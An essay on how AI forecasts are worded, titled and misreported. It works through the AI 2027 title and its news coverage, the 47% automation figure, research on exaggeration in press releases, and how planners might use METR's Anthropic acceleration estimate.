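Losing trust can also be the right result. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their answers became more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. If Lifland's readers relied less on AI 2027 after learning that he had guessed important inputs, the warning would have worked, provided they didn't ignore the forecast altogether.

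A forecaster earns trust by being well calibrated, publishing her method and keeping her old forecasts where people can find them. Her wording can only stop readers from trusting her less than she deserves. The evidence favours giving a central figure followed by a range with its probability, attributing the uncertainty to the event rather than to her own lack of knowledge, and telling readers in advance that the forecast will change. She should also name what the range leaves out, because a general admission that nobody can know is likely to lose her more trust than a specific one.

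A label such as "this forecast relies on intuitive inputs" is close to the bare statements that damaged trust most in the experiments. Lifland could instead have written his warning like this: "We had to guess how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. Other reasonable guesses move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050."

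## Titles, headline years and press coverage

Many people will see only a forecast's title, however carefully the forecaster words the range and its warnings. The best-known AI forecast has a year in its title, but by the time it came out, its lead author and his main co-forecaster both thought AGI would probably arrive after that year.

### How AI 2027 got its year

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues began drafting AI 2027 in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He led the project, and the scenario's timing followed his view rather than an average of the authors' views. By the time they published it on 3 April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project.

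The team disclosed this, but not where most visitors would look. It was in the website's first footnote, and Kokotajlo posted about it elsewhere and told interviewers. The clearest statement was on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging. His post *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year (his mode), and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about 80% of possible futures.

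On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) introduced the scenario as their "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as their goal, though they added that it was one of many possible futures. Few visitors would have worked out that a best guess can be earlier than the median forecast. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a paragraph explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They linked those two words to a web page about right-skewed histograms.

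In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo thought a year's difference barely changed the scenario's implications. The title came from a survey of the team. Colleagues had persuaded Kokotajlo that it should be short and include "27", and he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He now thinks only his third choice would have been better.

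Lifland also defends the choice of 2027 itself. Everyone on the team considered it one of the most likely years, or close to it. He thinks a scenario can fairly use a forecaster's most likely year if it falls roughly between her 15% and 85% quantiles and she is open about the choice. He values scenarios because they reach a wide audience and make the subject feel more urgent than an abstract argument would. He denies that the team explicitly considered how well the date would spread, though he gave some weight to warning people that things could change very soon.

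### Credibility and reach

Critics thought the title would damage the authors' reputation if superintelligence hadn't arrived by the end of 2027, because people would remember the year and forget the footnote. People might also stop listening to other researchers who had warned about AI without naming a year. One critic wondered whether the authors had chosen a near date to frighten people, which would risk exhausting the public and raising a false alarm. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

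Nobody could have declared a title without a year, such as "What Superintelligence Looks Like", wrong on 1 January 2028. A more sympathetic reader overlooked this option when arguing that the title hardly matters. In that reader's view, nobody will hold the exact year against the authors if AI has obviously transformed the world by the end of 2027, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected them from criticism.

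Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its website had nearly one million early visitors, but nobody knows how many came because of the date. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of the scenario's success, which suggests that the same story might have done almost as well under another title.

AI 2027 treats its ending more carefully than its year. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other humanity survives. Lifland says he and his co-authors wrote two partly because a single ending might make people think they were more confident than they were. They could have treated the date the same way by adding a short passage in which everything happens four years later.

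A bare year also doesn't name an event, so people can attach it to whichever event they find most striking. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Yet Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by claiming that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. That is about three years before the extinction in the darker ending, and it ignores the other ending.

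The *AI 2027* team considered renaming the scenario but thought it would take a lot of effort just to repeat what they had said from the start. They planned a companion called "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median, but their next large scenario was *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Axios describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it isn't a prediction. Someone who sees the two titles side by side could easily conclude that the group has moved its forecast by 13 years.

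By November 2026, the AI 2027 authors again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If one arrives then, many people will say the title was right, but it will have been right partly by luck, because in April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought a later date was more likely.

### The delay reported in January 2026

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with a website where visitors could change the inputs. On 6 January, the Guardian ran *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026), which reported that the group had moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The Irish Examiner ran the same text under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

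The old year was a mode, meaning the single most likely year. The new dates came from the website's default display, which set every input to Lifland's median value. The story presented them as the revised expectations of Kokotajlo and his co-authors, but Kokotajlo would have chosen different inputs. Even Lifland may not have forecast 2034 himself, since he adjusted the model's dates before giving his own.

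The table compares the change newspapers reported with the changes in each forecaster's median. It uses the group's convention that a year given without a month means the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: the scenario's date, then the website's default | Late 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |
| AGI: Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
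| AGI: Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. But more than half of the apparent delay in Kokotajlo's forecast came from comparing different kinds of figures, different milestones and different people's inputs.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* made the same comparison and reported a delay of about three years. But it also said that the old scenario had placed superintelligence in 2027 and that the new date was 2034, which implies a delay of seven years. Both the Independent and the Guardian quoted a post on X that undermined their comparison, in which Kokotajlo wrote that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The Independent introduced the post as Kokotajlo's explanation of the December update, but he had written it in November.

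According to the AI Futures Project, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also compared the old mode with the new model's output. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. This second comparison at least used his own forecast, but it still compared a most likely year with the date by which he put the probability at 50%.

The group also accused the Guardian of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. That accusation fits Inc much better. It seems harsh on the Guardian, whose article described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and mentioned that some of the authors had longer timelines.

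Other outlets dropped qualifications when they retold the story. The Guardian had written that autonomous coding was likely in the early 2030s. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), a Hungarian retelling, changed this to the early 2030s at the earliest. Arab48's *خبير ذكاء اصطناعي بارز يؤجل توقعاته حول "نهاية البشرية" بفعل الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) made 2034 the earliest date for superintelligence. It also moved the destruction of humanity in the original scenario from mid-2030 to the mid-2030s. "At the earliest" is a serious error because it turns a central estimate into a lower bound. Lifland gave a 10% chance at the time that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027, but a reader of the Hungarian version would have thought he had ruled that out.

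Unlike some other retellings, HotNews.ro's Romanian article *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* kept the caveat that the scenario was only one of the possibilities, though its headline was about the expert changing his mind.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison of modes with medians wrong but "tricky", because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. Journalists needed those figures to compare like with like. The group had labelled the website's default inputs as Lifland's in an explanation at the top left of the page, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs after the articles came out.

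The AI Futures Project also wrote to the contact address of each publication. In a comment on its correction, it reported that only one publication had replied, and that the publication denied anything was wrong with its article. Another commenter recommended writing directly to the reporters and their editors.

### "In 2027 After All"

Ten months later, the group caused similar trouble with the headline of its own post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

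"Looks like" is a hedge, but it could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. "After all" suggests that the authors had predicted 2027, wavered and then been proved right, which is close to the story they had tried to correct in January. The title also leaves out the condition, which matters because the post calls for an industry-wide pause, and if companies follow that advice, the event in the title may not happen.

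People then quoted the forecast in several ways during November 2026.

| Where | Claim | What it leaves out or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, quoted by Mother Jones | It "seems like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all | No probability and no condition |
| Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* | "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027" | A 35–65% chance of TED-AI becomes a prediction of something stronger |
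| Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* | Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year" | A chance "higher than 50%" before 2029 becomes an expectation for 2027 |

Kokotajlo himself left out the odds and the condition in the sentence Mother Jones quoted. The article added that many of the premises behind such forecasts remain contested, and it described OpenAI data that showed only a small increase in the company's rate of progress.

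Tadepalli and Patel know the subject, and both gave the probabilities before shortening them. Tadepalli reported the 35–65% range in the sentence just before his summary. But that range includes chances below one half. Lifland also uses "superintelligence" for AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, which is a higher standard than TED-AI. Patel wrote in the podcast summary that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, which is compatible with a chance well below 50% for 2027. Journalists who know less about these forecasts will shorten them in the same way.

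The same shorthand can change how people plan. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. The title reflects only his view that plans needing more time than this are bad, but he thinks plans that fail if AI takes longer are bad too.

### The 47% of American jobs

*The Future of Employment* (Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. This became one of the most widely quoted figures about technology and work, and people often cited it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

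Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether up-to-date equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They labelled each occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine features of a job, such as how much persuasion or finger dexterity it requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 70% and low-risk if it was below 30%. High-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, medium-risk occupations 19% and low-risk occupations 33%.

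So the 47% is the share of workers in occupations above a chosen cutoff. A cutoff of 60% or 80% would have given a different figure from the same results. The 47% also isn't the average probability. Based on the three groups, the average could be anywhere from about 39%, if every occupation were at the bottom of its group, to about 70%, if every one were at the top.

Frey and Osborne wrote in their abstract that about 47% of US employment was "at risk". In the paper itself, they explained that these jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They explicitly didn't estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, since that also depends on wages, regulation and whether employers want the machines. Anyone who read only the abstract missed the time frame and the fact that the figure wasn't a forecast of job losses.

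In 2015, the Bank of England's chief economist, Andy Haldane, used the method to suggest that automation could threaten up to 15 million British jobs, and newspapers put the number in their headlines. The BBC also used the method in an online tool that gave people a percentage for their own occupation. A bookkeeper who saw a very high percentage had no easy way to learn that it came from a model trained on 70 yes-or-no judgments.

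Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, looked at what individual workers do instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same risk. Many bookkeepers, for example, also work in teams or deal with people face to face. They estimated that 9% of US jobs were highly automatable. That figure also depends on a method and a threshold, and neither the 9% nor the 47% is a count of jobs that will disappear. But the fivefold gap between them shows how much of the 47% came from treating whole occupations as single units.

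Frey and Osborne later complained that people had misread their paper as a forecast of mass unemployment. The US had more jobs in 2023 than in 2013, which refutes that reading but not the paper, because Frey and Osborne never predicted the number of jobs.

### Where exaggeration enters

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated stories. Petroc Sumner and colleagues checked this in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories that covered the research.

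| Exaggeration beyond the paper | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release led to the same number of stories, about seven in ten stories that exaggerated cause and effect would have followed a release that had already exaggerated it. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

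Exaggeration can start in a paper's abstract, before anyone writes a press release. Amélie Yavchitz and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, checked press releases about 70 medical trials for spin, meaning wording that made a treatment seem more beneficial than the results showed. They found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts and in 47% of the press releases. Spin in the abstract was the only factor they linked to spin in the release.

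These studies can't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because some findings may tempt scientists, press officers and journalists alike to exaggerate. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports a randomized trial with nine press offices and 312 releases. The researchers assigned releases to have headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, both, or neither.

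The trial's main comparison was inconclusive on caveats. They appeared in 15% of stories about releases assigned to have one and 10% of stories about the other releases. Press officers had made the two groups more alike by adding caveats to releases that weren't supposed to have them. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by what they actually contained, caveats appeared in 20% of stories if the release had one and in almost none if it didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence, because press officers' choices could have affected the result.

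Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage. Of the releases assigned to have a caveat, 53% made the news, compared with 56% of the others. Of the releases that actually contained a caveat, 66% made the news, compared with 52% of those that didn't. An earlier observational study of 996 releases by Sumner's group also found no drop in coverage for releases with caveats, and news stories were much more likely to include caveats when the release did.

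Forecasters therefore have little reason to leave out a caveat to attract journalists. They also can't count on journalists to repeat it, since about four in five stories dropped the caveat even when the press release had one. Careful wording in the release's headline and main claim carried over more often. When releases were compared by their actual content, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the release's headline did, and 32% if it didn't. The two measures aren't equivalent, but forecasters may do better to put the uncertainty in the main claim than to add it afterwards.

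All this research concerns health news, where university press offices write for reporters who cover science every day. AI forecasters often publish on their own websites, so they act as their own press office. The January coverage only partly fits the pattern. Journalists made the faulty comparison themselves, but they took the old year from the scenario's title and the new year from the first number on a website.

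### Writing for people who see one line

A title works best when it names the event and leaves the year to the text. If the title has to include the year, it also needs a word such as "could" or "probably" that matches the forecaster's probability. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 would have justified "could". People often drop the subtitle when they share or cite a work, so a qualifier placed there can get lost.

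An abstract should state any limits that affect what its numbers mean. Frey and Osborne could have written: "About 47% of US workers are in occupations that machines could probably take over within a decade or two. We don't estimate how many jobs will actually go." This is longer than their sentence, but a journalist who copied only the first sentence would still have reported that the 47% was about what machines could do.

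The default setting of an interactive model works like a headline, because many visitors will quote the first date they see. Switching the default from Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo's stopped people from mistaking one man's view for the other's, but a reporter could still mistake Kokotajlo's view for the whole group's. The page could open with both forecasters' results side by side, each with a name, a median and an 80% range. A date calculated from median inputs may not be anyone's forecast, so the page should show the median of the simulation runs instead.

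When forecasters change a forecast, they should compare the old and new numbers for journalists. The December announcement could have opened with "Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April and is now the end of 2030", which would have given reporters under deadline a correct sentence to copy.

A forecast has to stay true when quoted alone. Kokotajlo told followers in November 2025 that his date was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and a newspaper can easily cut a hedge that comes after the date. "There's about an even chance by 2030" is harder to misquote, because the probability comes first and the date means little without it. Conditions also belong in the same sentence as the forecast, because a separate sentence that begins "This assumes" will usually be cut.

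The title of the November post could follow these rules at almost no cost:

| Version | Title |
|---|---|
| Original | "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" |
| Rewritten | "Superhuman AI Researchers Will Probably Arrive in 2027 Unless We Slow Down" |

The new title is one word longer. It names the milestone that the forecasters called likely, replaces "looks like" with a word that means a chance above one half, and drops the suggestion that they had been right all along. "Unless we slow down" adds two things missing from the original title, the forecast's condition and what the forecasters wanted readers to do about it.

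## Reading a published forecast before acting on it

Suppose a health department wants to replace the old software that runs its hospitals. The work would start in January 2027, take six years and cost $30 million. It would save $100 million if it were finished before an automated coder arrived, and nothing otherwise, because the automated coder could rewrite the software for almost nothing. A planner finds a forecast that gives a median wait of five years for an automated coder, sees that this is shorter than the project, and cancels it.

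She has treated the median as a deadline, which gives the project no chance of finishing first. If the wait follows the earlier lognormal distribution, with a median of 5 years and a sigma of 1, the chance is about 43%. The natural logarithm of 6/5 is 0.18, and 43% of a bell curve lies more than 0.18 standard deviations above its middle. The expected saving is therefore $43 million, well above the cost. The chance also rises with each year that passes without an automated coder, to 52% after two years and 73% after four.

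She could also make the opposite mistake of writing "2032" next to the milestone and ignoring it until then. The same forecast gives an 18% chance that the coder arrives within two years. Criminals could use such a system to find security flaws in old hospital software, so the department shouldn't leave backups and basic repairs until the 2030s.

### When a plan needs one date

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* for acting on the whole distribution of possible dates. He argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, so people should prepare for it to happen early and also start work that will be useful only if it takes much longer. A group can do this more easily than one person, because some members can work on emergency measures while others train students or build institutions.

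Many decisions need a single date, such as the end of a contract or the deadline a minister gives a builder. A planner can choose that date from a probability distribution by weighing the consequences of being early against those of being late.

Suppose the department is deciding when its protections against AI-assisted attacks should be ready. If they are ready early, upkeep costs $1 million a year until the coder arrives. If they are late, damage costs $9 million a year from the coder's arrival until they are ready. If F is the chance that the coder arrives before the chosen date, delaying that date slightly saves upkeep in proportion to 1 − F and adds damage in proportion to 9F. These are equal when F is 10%, so the best date is the forecast's 10% quantile, in mid-2028.

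The median would be the right date only if the two costs were equal. If upkeep cost three times as much as the damage, the department should wait until the 75% quantile, in late 2036. The planner will have to guess these costs, but a rough guess is enough, because the best date stays within 2028 if damage is anywhere from 5 to 15 times as expensive as upkeep.

### Questions to ask about a forecast

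An official, editor or planner can ask these questions before using someone else's number:

1. What event or quantity does it describe?
2. Is it a most likely value, a median, a mean or something else?
3. What does it assume?
4. Whose range comes with it, and does the range show sampling error, one person's beliefs or disagreement between people?
5. Did a model produce the number, or does someone believe it after considering everything they know?
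6. What evidence has someone withheld?
7. What did the same people say last time?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good report to practise on, because METR answered most of these questions and many news stories left the answers out. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 people there to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The report mostly measures the recent past, but many people have used it to predict 2027.

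### What METR measured

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, an article on a French technology site, Thomas advises readers to ask what has doubled. He gives the example of an index that used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30. He points out that readers can't tell from this how much time each team saves or when the next Claude will come out. The estimate also covers only one company.

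The more exact figure of 1.9 is how many times faster Anthropic's benchmark index has grown since October 2025 than before. It isn't a median or a mode, and it depends on how the trend is drawn. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways. A one-off jump when the larger Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted the data well. On METR's trend the index gains about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the change. At 1.63 times that earlier pace, next year might bring 25 points. METR's analysis does count against a jump with no lasting change in pace.

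The estimate depends on the index being a fair measure of progress. METR worried that easily checked tasks exaggerate improvement, but it also thought the index had sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects. Anyone who extends the doubled pace into 2027 also has to assume that nothing will slow Anthropic down. METR saw no major obstacles over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. In September, while METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

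### Whose ranges they are

METR gives two ranges, but only the narrower one, 1.5 to 2.8 for growth in the index, is a confidence interval. For the wider range, 1.3 to 3, METR wrote only that it "would not be surprised" by a value near either end, and it gave no probability. Zvi labels the wider range "CI" in his summary, so his readers may think it was calculated statistically.

METR's staff didn't all agree, either, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Most of the people on the project came to accept the doubling, but the report's summary doesn't show how far the others differed.

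The 1.9 comes from a calculation, while "about twice" is what METR's staff believe after also considering interviews and confidential data. The figures are so close that readers can easily miss this difference in source. METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration is also a belief.

That 80% is easy to misread as the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. If the pace has doubled, the acceleration accounts for half of current progress, and 80% of that half is 40% of the total. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working alone.

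Anthropic's employees gave a far larger estimate in informal Slack polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would only double its overall speed.

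### What Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This argument is reasonable, though Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares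 to the public that month and had an interest in how the report looked. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models.

The redactions are a reason to be less confident in METR's estimate, but not a good reason to raise or lower it. Zvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

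### What METR and Anthropic had said before

Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September and later, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, about 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Part of the increase across the three figures therefore comes from added data, though a reader might take all of it as a pace that is rising month by month.

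In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These disagreements make it less likely that METR simply adopted Anthropic's view.

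The evidence may also become harder to interpret. Two weeks after the November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn in the rest of the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How news outlets reported it

The outlets all reported a doubling, but they differed in how much of the uncertainty they kept.

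| Source | Main figure | Ranges given | Share of the acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Huamani (AP) | About twice | None | "Much of" it |
| The Indian Express | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | A majority |
| Thomas | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | No figure |
| Infobae | About twice, and 1.9 times | Both | About 80% |
| Zvi | About twice, and 1.9 times | Both, with one mislabelled | A majority |

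Other outlets carried the AP story, so many people probably read the finding without any range. The omission matters because at 1.3 times the old pace, a year brings as much progress as about 16 months did before, while at 3 times it brings as much as three years did. The longer version published by ETV Bharat does warn that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, and it explains the redactions.

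AP's wording also changed two of METR's claims. AP's first sentence describes Anthropic as "developing" its systems about twice as quickly, which could mean that the company finishes new models in half the time. The longer version later reports that researchers found "no 'bottlenecks'", when METR had merely seen no evidence of significant ones.

News outlets also reported the polls of Anthropic's staff differently. The Indian Express listed the twelvefold gain as an average among its key takeaways but left out METR's opinion of such polls. Infobae wrote that staff worked "up to" 12 times faster, which turns the average into a maximum, but it reported that METR considered the answers very weak evidence.

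An editor with room for one sentence could write, "METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did before late 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times." This sentence keeps the quantity, the comparison period and the wider range.

### Testing a plan against the range

The health department's planner can apply METR's figures to her project if she assumes that the forecast with the five-year median was based on the old pace of progress, and that the wait is inversely proportional to the pace.

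| Pace compared with before | Median wait | Coder arrives within two years | Project finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 years | 18% | 43% |
| 1.3 times | 3.8 years | 26% | 33% |
| 2 times | 2.5 years | 41% | 19% |
| 3 times | 1.7 years | 57% | 10% |

The project costs $30 million and could save $100 million, so it needs at least a 30% chance of finishing first to break even. It meets that threshold at 1.3 times the old pace but not at twice the old pace, so METR's range doesn't settle the decision. The planner could pay for only the first year, choose work that will be useful either way, and reconsider in 2028. The decision about protections against attack is easier, because every row strengthens the case for starting them now.

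The table may exaggerate the change, because the forecaster may have already allowed for some acceleration and the main obstacle to an automated coder may be something other than progress on well-specified tasks. If the pace keeps rising, the table would understate the change. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by years after reading the same report, but a department can put a break clause in a contract without choosing a new date.

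### How officials use probabilities

In 1997, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would peak at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city built its flood defences a few feet higher than that, but the river reached 54 feet and flooded most of the city. Past forecasts had often been wrong by enough to make a peak that high a serious possibility. But the service had published a single figure, and many people took it as the maximum. The Grand Forks officials used that figure in roughly the same way the planner used her five-year median.

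Officials who are given probabilities can still use them badly. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates from about 30% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. He told them it was a coin toss and approved the raid anyway. Most of the estimates were well above 50%, so he had treated his advisers' disagreement as an absence of evidence. Readers may be tempted to do the same when p(doom) estimates vary widely.

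An experiment by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gives more systematic evidence. They asked national security professionals to evaluate proposals for risky actions, with the chances stated in either words or numbers. People who saw numbers were less willing to support the actions and more willing to gather further information first. So numbers may encourage delay, at least when acting looks like the risky choice. In AI policy, officials could see either passing a strict law or not passing one as the risky choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a number would make them more or less likely to support the law.

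Groups have more trouble with uncertainty than individuals do. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten people play a game in which everyone lost money unless the group contributed enough to prevent a disaster. When players knew the exact amount needed, most groups contributed it. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that a smaller total would be enough. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had little effect. The game was about climate change, but AI companies face a similar problem if they try to agree on a pause without knowing which level of capability is dangerous.

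People who oppose a policy can also deliberately use uncertainty as an argument against it. In 2002, the American political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. A forecaster who publishes an honest range for an AI milestone should expect someone to argue that governments can wait to act until the range narrows.

When a forecast is for an arrival date, more uncertainty often strengthens the case for preparing early. The planner's forecast, with a median of five years and a sigma of 1, gives an 18% chance of arrival within two years. With the same median and a sigma of only 0.3, the chance would be about 0.1%. Waiting makes sense if useful evidence will arrive soon and the delay would do little harm, but a wide range isn't evidence of either.

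### Forecasts that were too slow

A narrow AI forecast can miss by underestimating progress, as the superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts did in Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison. People who worry about overconfident forecasts usually have early dates in mind.

METR's report provided another example within weeks. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. If Greenblatt was predicting the same quantity, METR's range started at 1.3, the top of his. An official who planned around his range would have been unprepared for a doubled pace, even though the forecast sounded cautious.

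Moving every date two years earlier because of such misses could easily repeat the mistake in the other direction. A wider range would have been safer. Suppose Greenblatt's range had been an 80% range, and a second forecaster had said 1 to 2.5. The earlier scoring rule penalizes both width and misses, so lower scores are better. If the true pace was 1.9, Greenblatt would score 6.15 and the second forecaster 1.5. If it was 1.3, which METR wouldn't find surprising, Greenblatt would score 0.15 and the second forecaster would still score 1.5.
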